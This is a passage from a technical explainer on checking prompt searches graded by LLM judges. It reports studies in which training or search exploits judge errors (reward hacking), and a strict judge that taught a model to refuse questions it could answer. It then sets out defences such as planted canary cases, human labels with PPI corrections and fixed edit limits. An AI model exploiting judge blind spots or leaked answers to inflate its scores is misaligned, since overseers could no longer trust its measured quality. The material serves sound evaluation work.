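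On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, S1 lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and Soumik concludes that developers should avoid S1 on such data. But S1 is correct only if the judge chooses the better answer in both orders, while the basic prompt has to be right in only one. When ties are always wrong, S1 therefore cannot score higher than the basic prompt, apart from random variation. A prompt search can instead count a tie as half a win for each of the two prompts being compared, which averages the results from the two orders.

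In Soumik's results, S5 raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%, but the other judges gained at most 4 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing. Writing the analysis first therefore appears useful for some judges, but it does not reliably produce a large gain.

Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. S8 moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. With 50 pairs per judge, most of the individual changes could be chance, but S8 did not reduce length bias overall. Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with S8, even though its agreement improved by 11.5 points. S5 lowered that preference to 0.49. A developer who chose the method with the highest agreement could therefore make a prompt search reward formatting more.

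### A more capable judge

A more capable judge might leave fewer errors for a search to exploit. It is less clear whether the judge needs to be good in absolute terms or only better than the model it grades. Wang (2026) studied this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The training adjusted the models' weights to make a judge accept more of their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but no reference answer.

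Wang measured each judge's initial ability with the AUC, the probability that it gives a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A second measure tracks how far training fooled the judge:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% later, h is 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. h reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of test problems before training.

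| Judge | AUC before training | h late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |

The larger judge in each family was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict this across families, since h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the best judge only prevented a decline. It also accepted fluent solutions with simple mistakes, including one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

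Average test accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Wang also trained both models with a reward based on the correct answers. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so its lack of improvement was specific to the judges. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so Wang's short training run may have been unable to improve it much.

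One comparison is evidence against relying on the judge's lead. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, yet it reached an h of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. Across the 12 combinations, h late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead. The difference between these correlations is too uncertain to rule out either explanation, especially because many combinations share a model or a judge.

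These numbers do not apply directly to prompt search, because training can adjust billions of weights, whereas a search tries a limited number of instructions. Wang's judges were also small and answered yes or no without reasoning. But a search may also reward answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Wang's judges accepted some wrong solutions before training, and training made such solutions more common. A prompt could likewise produce more of the errors a judge accepts, for example by asking for a confident explanation of every complaint. The supplier should therefore test how well a judge separates good summaries from bad ones, since a judge can be large, or more capable than the model writing the summaries, and still do this poorly.

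### A stricter judge

A lenient judge rewards bad outputs, so a developer may raise the score needed to pass. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how this can create a different problem. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

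At its default threshold, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35%. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. It gives rewards for two sets of questions, calculated from the true answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column covers the capitals of former states that the model knew before training.

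| Judge used for training | True reward, PopQA | True reward, NQ-open | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 61.1 | Not applicable |
| Qwen3.5 9B, default threshold | 81.7 | 61.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 63.7 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 63.8 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default threshold | 84.2 | 65.2 | 0% |

A stricter judge helped on NQ-open but did considerable harm on PopQA. Among the 750 PopQA training questions, Llama had correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. At its strictest setting, the judge rejected 11 of those answers, and Llama learned to refuse nearly all questions of this kind. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

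They also showed that the 12 verdicts caused most of the loss. In one experiment, they copied a judge's other rejections but set these 12 verdicts by hand. Accepting all 12 answers led Llama to refuse 5% of new questions about capitals, while rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. Its overall rate of "I don't know" barely changed, so an average would have hidden the problem.

The results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 support using a more capable judge, since it improved the true reward and the model lost none of these capitals. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which could favour it, although human annotators agreed with its decisions on 93% of the items they settled.

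A prompt search might drop a whole category of information by turning a few rejections into an explicit rule. Suppose a strict judge fails several summaries for mentioning a customer's illness, which it labels irrelevant. The rewriting model could then add "Leave out personal circumstances" to the prompt, and staff would no longer learn from the summaries which customers depend on medical equipment. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing, so how often this happens is unknown.

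### What an average of several judges removes

Suppose judges A and B both add a point for confident wording. Judge A also adds a point for bullet points, while judge B subtracts one. Averaging their grades removes the effect of bullet points, but confident wording still adds a full point.

The same happens with any number of judges. Let q be the quality of an output, c an error that all the judges share, and u_j the separate error of judge j. The judge's score is

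r_j = q + c + u_j

and the average of k judges is

q + c + (u_1 + … + u_k)/k

If the separate errors are independent and each has variance v, their sum has variance kv. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves v/k. If the shared error is also independent of them, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + v/k

If both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 2 for one judge, 1.5 for two and 1.2 for five. It never falls below 1, however many judges the developer adds.

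The earlier example of a search over 20 prompts also applies here if the judges' separate errors replace the noise. Adding a second judge then raises the winner's average quality from 1.08 to 1.18. An unlimited number of judges would raise it to 1.32, still well below the 1.87 reached with a perfect scorer. The winner's average shared error rises by the same amounts, just as judge bias did when more validation tasks reduced the noise.

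Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of independent judges. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between judges, that number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four scoring models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

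Disagreement between judges does not measure the error they share. If two judges give a summary 8 and 4, at least one is wrong, but their errors may cancel in the average. If both give it 8, they may be right, or both may overrate it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish these last two possibilities. A score is the true quality plus the judge's error, so adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same.

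Finding a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, and a stronger LLM may not be good enough. If the stronger model makes random errors, comparing the panel with it makes those errors look like errors the whole panel shares. This may make the estimate of 1.5 effective judges too low. Two outside measures can correct for this, but only if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two candidate models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended tasks. With so little agreement, the estimated shared error depends heavily on which model the developer chooses.

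### What panels achieve in practice

Afrin and Shihab also tested every possible panel from a set of five scoring models. Each panel chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems with known answers. For 44 of the problems, at least one solution was correct. The average of all five scores selected a correct solution for 12 problems, while the single model that had done best on separate data did so for 9. That difference could be due to chance.

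A comparison with the average of all five individual models gave a clearer result. The full panel's success rate was 2.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its selections less. Taking the lowest of the five scores, giving some models more weight or penalising disagreement did no better than a plain average. These results come from one small model that succeeded in only about 3% of attempts, so the benefit may differ elsewhere.

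Yue and Vance found that judges from different developers can share a specific error, which a majority vote then doesn't correct. When they compared judges from four laboratories, 76% to 88% of the correct PopQA answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. They then used a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states, and the two models they trained refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

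Several judges can still help if their errors differ. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GMPO, which uses several small models to select prompt edits. GMPO first estimates which parts of a prompt matter most, and a generator proposes changes. It then chooses between the edits by combining the models' cross-entropy losses, which are high when a model gives the target text a low probability. An edit that suits only one model therefore lowers the combined loss less than an edit that suits all of them.

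Zhao, Wang and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics, reasoning, instruction-following and safety benchmarks, at a much lower cost. This is the most direct evidence that pooling judges can improve a prompt search. But the gains are for the full method, and its new way of finding important parts of the prompt may account for some of them. The judges also do a different job from those that grade complaint summaries, because a cross-entropy loss compares a model's predictions with a target text, which the energy supplier doesn't have. The supplier would have to pool the judges' opinions of quality instead, including any preferences they share.

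## Checking a winning prompt with human labels, held-out tasks and fixed rules

Adding more judges doesn't remove an error they all share, so the energy supplier needs people to grade some of the summaries. Staff can't read thousands of them, but a few hundred human verdicts, or labels, show how often the judge is wrong, and the supplier can use that error rate to correct the judge's score.

### Correcting a pass rate

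Suppose the judge passes or fails each summary. Its sensitivity is the share of good summaries that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad summaries that it fails. If a share θ of the summaries is good, then

judge pass rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the good summaries that the judge passes, and the second counts the bad ones. Solving for θ gives the correction:

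estimated true rate = (judge pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, suppose 60% of the summaries are good and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge passes 69% of all summaries, made up of 57% that are good and 12% that are bad. The correction gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39/0.65 = 0.60.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval. Write p for the judge's pass rate on n outputs, q₁ for its sensitivity, estimated from m₁ good outputs, and q₀ for its specificity, estimated from m₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

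[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels.

In the example, suppose staff have labelled 100 good and 100 bad summaries, and the judge has graded so many others that the first term is negligible. The 95% margin of error is still about 7 points. Staff would get the same margin by labelling 200 summaries chosen at random and ignoring the judge, so here the judge saves them no work.

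Lee and colleagues found something similar in real data. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise result than the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini would have on AlpacaEval. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed about 85% before this correction can reduce the number of labels needed. In one of their examples, about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 10 points, but this is partly because the estimated true rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

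### Why a search breaks the correction

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs and the new ones. A prompt search can change those rates. For example, a new prompt could make bad summaries more convincing and so lower the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.40, without changing anything else.

| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are really good | 60% | 60% |
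| Judge's pass rate | 69% | 81% |
| Corrected with labels from the original prompt | 60% | 78.5% |
| Corrected with labels from the prompt's own outputs | 60% | 60% |

The judge's scores show a gain of 12 points that doesn't exist, and using the old labels in the formula increases this false gain to 18.5 points. The formula divides by 0.65, so it magnifies any difference caused by a change in the judge's errors. The supplier must therefore collect new labels for the winning prompt's own outputs.

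Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the share of good outputs differs between the labelled data and the test data, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates may stay the same when the supplier runs the same prompt on a more difficult month of complaints. They are much less likely to stay the same after a search, since a prompt may have won precisely because the judge passes its bad summaries.

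*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reused labels can mislead. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

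The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. For Mistral Large as judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but sharing them can still give wrong results when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

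These were ordinary models that nobody had optimised against the judge. The mismatch after a prompt search could be worse.

Fresh labels remove the bias from the corrected rate, but the rate is still imprecise. If staff label a random 200 of the new prompt's summaries, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because the correction formula now divides by 0.35. An estimate from the staff's labels alone would have a margin of about 7 points.

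### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't divide by anything. It measures how much the judge overrates a random sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's score. For the new prompt, it might go as follows:

1. The judge grades 2,000 of the new prompt's summaries and passes 81%.
2. Staff and the judge both grade another 200, chosen at random. The judge passes 83% of these, and the staff pass 62%.
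3. The judge has overrated the sample by 21 points, so the supplier subtracts 21 from 81 and gets 60%.

The staff's labels alone would have given 62%. But the judge passed slightly more of these 200 summaries than of the other 2,000, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average, and PPI adjusts for this.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, so the judge can be biased in any way. The labelled summaries must be a random sample of the outputs that the supplier wants to know about, which rules out a sample from the original prompt or a collection of interesting failures.

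A poor judge can add more noise than it removes. With the error rates in this example, the plain PPI estimate is very slightly less precise than the 200 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by mixing the two:

estimate = λ · (PPI estimate) + (1 − λ) · (average of the human labels)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If s is the human verdict, s̃ the judge's, n the number of labelled outputs and N the number that only the judge has graded, the best weight is

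λ = Cov(s, s̃) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(s̃)]

The judge's weight for the new prompt is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 61%, and the margin of error falls from 6.8 points with human labels alone to 6.2. A useless judge would get a weight near zero, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only correction that showed Gemma was better. But it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which excludes the true lead of 4.8. Results with a second judge were similar. The error may come from one unlucky sample rather than a fault in the method, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, and the same labels would shift the estimates for both judges in the same direction.

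Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, put the Rogan–Gladen correction and PPI in one mathematical framework and worked out when PPI-style estimates have the smaller variance. PPI is a fairly easy choice for a prompt search, because the main attraction of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that developers can reuse its labels, which is unsafe here.

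Researchers have also tried to build the judge's errors into the estimate from the start. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, which it lets vary between kinds of output. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that no number of pairwise comparisons by a judge can separate quality from a preference for a certain presentation. A statistical model that appears to separate them relies on an assumption, which the paper proposes testing with a few trusted labels. It also proposes having the judge compare paired renderings, which present the same content in different ways.

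### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling any such method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass–fail verdicts and the human ones. For pass–fail grades and randomly chosen outputs, they prove that no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

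labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. PPI++ reaches this limit.

In the supplier's example, ρ² is 0.47 for the original prompt, so 200 labels are worth at most about 380. For the new prompt, ρ² is 0.19 and 200 labels are worth at most about 247, so the search has made the judge less useful for checking the winning prompt.

Dorner and colleagues then consider a judge that agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades produces good outputs. They prove that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

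For example, suppose 90% of a system's outputs are good, and the judge rejects every bad output and an equal number of good ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 180 labels alone. A judge that passed everything would also agree with people 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

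In practice, the savings were often smaller. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two but came close for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to four. Checking whether a summary contains the right refund amount may well be easier than writing the summary, but deciding whether it omits anything important requires much the same reading of the complaint.

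Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate can't replace human labels. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of outputs can overrate one prompt by up to 15 percentage points and underrate another by up to 15. The agreement rate therefore guarantees that the judge ranks two prompts correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points, and prompts compared late in a search rarely differ by that much.

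### How large a human check has to be

The supplier mainly wants to know whether the new prompt is better than the old one. The most direct test is to show staff both prompts' summaries of the same complaint, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is better. If the prompts are equally good, staff should prefer each one's summaries about half the time.

The table gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. It leaves out ties. The hours assume four minutes per pair, twice the time for one summary.

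| True win rate of the new prompt | Comparisons needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 3 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 13 hours |
| 55% | about 780 | 52 hours |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 327 hours |

The number comes from

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

where w is the true win rate. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the work. Many teams would stop at 100 comparisons, but with a true win rate of 55% this gives only about a 15% chance of a significant result. A check of that size can catch a prompt that staff clearly dislike, but it can't confirm a small improvement.

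Each comparison should use a different complaint. Having five people compare the same two summaries makes the verdict on that complaint more reliable but adds little information about the others.

An LLM judge could somewhat reduce the 780 human verdicts needed. If it agrees with staff on 80% of comparisons and errs equally in both directions, the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs (ρ²) is 0.36 near a win rate of 50%. The supplier then needs about 500 human verdicts plus a large number from the judge.

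The supplier also needs to fix the number of comparisons in advance and count its attempts, because the winner's curse applies to the human check too. If it tests five new prompts that are exactly as good as the original, there is about a 12% chance that at least one appears significantly better.

### Held-out tasks, repeated searches and second judges

Human checks are expensive, so it makes sense to remove bad candidates by other means first. Each of the following checks detects only some faults.

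| Check | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks on new topics | Lucky scores, memorised facts | Judge bias, faulty scoring code |
| Several searches with different seeds | A gain that depends on one lucky run | Faults that every run shares |
| A judge from another model family | Tricks that work on one judge | Preferences that both judges share |
| Reading the prompt | Copied answers, unwanted limits, phrases aimed at the judge | Effects that are not visible in the text |
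| Fixed limits on edits | Bloated, broken or unsafe prompts | A harmful edit within the limits |
| Cases that no honest answer can pass | Leaked answers | Everything else |

The held-out test needs a split that keeps related examples on the same side, which a random split doesn't ensure. If a power cut leads to 30 complaints and some of them end up on each side, a prompt fitted to the facts of that power cut will also do well on the held-out complaints. Lumer and colleagues avoided this by splitting their tasks by source article, and the supplier could split its complaints by incident and by customer.

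An average gain also hides the tasks that got worse. In the same study, the winning prompts did better than the starting prompts on 287 of the 500 held-out tasks, worse on 147 and equally well on 66. Some of those losses are probably noise, but the supplier should read the complaints whose scores dropped most, because they may all be of the same kind.

Repeating the search with different seeds tests the search method more than the prompt. If a prompt does well on a large held-out set, it doesn't matter that another run might have found a worse one. Repetition matters when a developer claims that a method works or has to decide whether another search is worth running. If the developer runs five searches and uses the held-out set to pick the best prompt, that set can no longer serve as an independent test of the prompt.

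Adding a second judge takes little extra work, since it only has to grade outputs that already exist. If the gain disappears, the prompt probably exploited the first judge, or the second judge can't detect the improvement. A few human labels on summaries where the judges disagree can show which explanation is right. If the gain remains, it may still come from an error that both judges share.

### Reading the prompt

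A person can read a prompt in a few minutes and easily spot some faults. Very specific rules are harder to judge, because a good prompt may also contain them. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. "Complaints about medical equipment go to the priority team" could pass this test because it may be company policy, but "Mention the £140 refund" would fail because it comes from one complaint.

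Two rules with the same wording can come from different sources. A prompt can include an eight-week limit for replies if company policy sets one, but the limit may be wrong if the rewriting model inferred it from three failed cases.

A program can do part of this work. Wahi's system has an LLM reviewer look for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for names or reference numbers that occur in only one case, but ordinary code could find both. The system also requires any worked example to use invented details and state the principle behind it, which is hard if the example merely repeats one answer.

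Someone can also rewrite the winning prompt by hand, keeping only the general rules, and test that version. Lumer and colleagues did this and reproduced most of the gain. A hand-written version is shorter and easier to maintain, and whoever wrote it knows why each rule is there.

### Fixed rules for accepting a change

Wahi's system also applies fixed rules during the search. Before an LLM reviewer sees a proposed change, a program checks four things:

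- The change edits at most two instructions, unless the prompt needs restructuring.
- It adds at most one example.
- It doesn't tell the agent to open files, browse or run commands.
- The new prompt still has a valid structure and asks for the same output format.

The system rejects a change that fails any of these checks, even if the reviewer approves it. If the change passes and the reviewer approves it, the system applies it and reruns the training cases. It keeps the change only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

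Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Of the other seven, three told the agent to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, one replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and one involved a case that should have been impossible to pass.

The LLM reviewer had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate. Rerunning the tasks revealed the harm that the reviewer had missed by reading the changes. But the total of 13 includes other doubtful entries besides the placeholder prompt, which a human caught. Wahi attributes both example rejections to a mismatch between the rewriting model's instructions, which allowed three examples, and the program, which allowed one.

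A more serious problem with the pass-rate rule is that it still relies on the judge's verdicts in suites where an LLM judge decides what passes. The preamble of standard terms that one judge overvalued would easily satisfy the rule. The rule also keeps changes that make no difference, so a prompt can slowly fill with useless text even if every edit stays within the limits.

Wahi's held-out sets could rarely have caught such problems. One had 19 cases, but the others had four to eight, and suites with fewer than 20 cases often had no held-out set. With eight cases, one result changes the pass rate by 12.5 points. If a change lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 60% and the results are independent, the measured pass rate on eight cases has about a 27% chance of showing no drop.

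The checks themselves use few tokens. In the one run for which Wahi gives full figures, diagnosing failures, writing the change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the tasks.

### Test cases that no honest answer can pass

The faulty full-stop case in Wahi's contract suite exposed the copied answers by accident. Wahi now recommends planting such cases and calls them canaries, after the fake credentials that security teams leave for intruders to find.

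The energy supplier could do this with its check for account numbers by storing, in one record, an expected number that doesn't appear in the complaint. A summary can contain that number only if the task model has seen the stored answer or the prompt includes the number. The supplier should keep this record out of the training failures that the rewriting model reads. Otherwise, the rewriting model may add the false number to the prompt to fix the "error", and the number could then appear in a summary without any leak in the task model's environment.

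The method works however the answers leak, which a list of forbidden commands can't guarantee, but it detects only leaks. A prompt that doesn't use leaked answers but benefits from a strong judge bias will fail the planted case, as it should, and still have an inflated score on everything else. A system that copied answers selectively could also fail the planted case and go undetected, although Wahi hasn't observed this.

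### An order of checks for one winning prompt

Suppose a search has returned a prompt whose summaries pass 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the original. Before the search, the supplier set aside 1,000 complaints from incidents that don't appear in the search data. It can now run the checks that need no staff time first, and use staff time only on a prompt that passes them.

1. **Check the scoring.** A program confirms that every summary received a real grade, that no default values filled the gaps and that the planted cases failed. Someone reads 20 summaries alongside their grades.
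2. **Read and shorten the prompt.** The supplier deletes facts from individual complaints, limits that nobody asked for and stock phrases that only please the judge. All later checks use the shortened version.
3. **Run both prompts on the 1,000 held-out complaints.** The same judge grades the results, and the supplier calculates the difference with a confidence interval. If the gain has gone, the process ends here.
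4. **Grade the same summaries with a judge from another developer.** If the two judges disagree about the gain, staff read some of the summaries that divide them before anyone goes further.
5. **Label 200 of the new prompt's summaries.** Staff choose pass or fail without seeing the judge's verdicts, which takes about seven hours. If the prompt is the one in the earlier example, PPI++ will put its true pass rate near 60%, give or take about 6 points, and the labels will show that the judge passes more than half of the bad summaries. The supplier then has no reason to think the new prompt is better, and it knows which fault in the judge to work on.
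6. **Compare the two prompts in pairs.** If the labels do support a gain, staff compare summaries from both prompts on complaints they haven't yet seen. The supplier decides beforehand whether to look for a 60% win rate with 194 comparisons or a 55% win rate with about 780.

If staff don't prefer the new summaries, the supplier keeps the original prompt. If it uses what it learned from the held-out complaints to change the judge or the prompt, it will need new ones for the next search.
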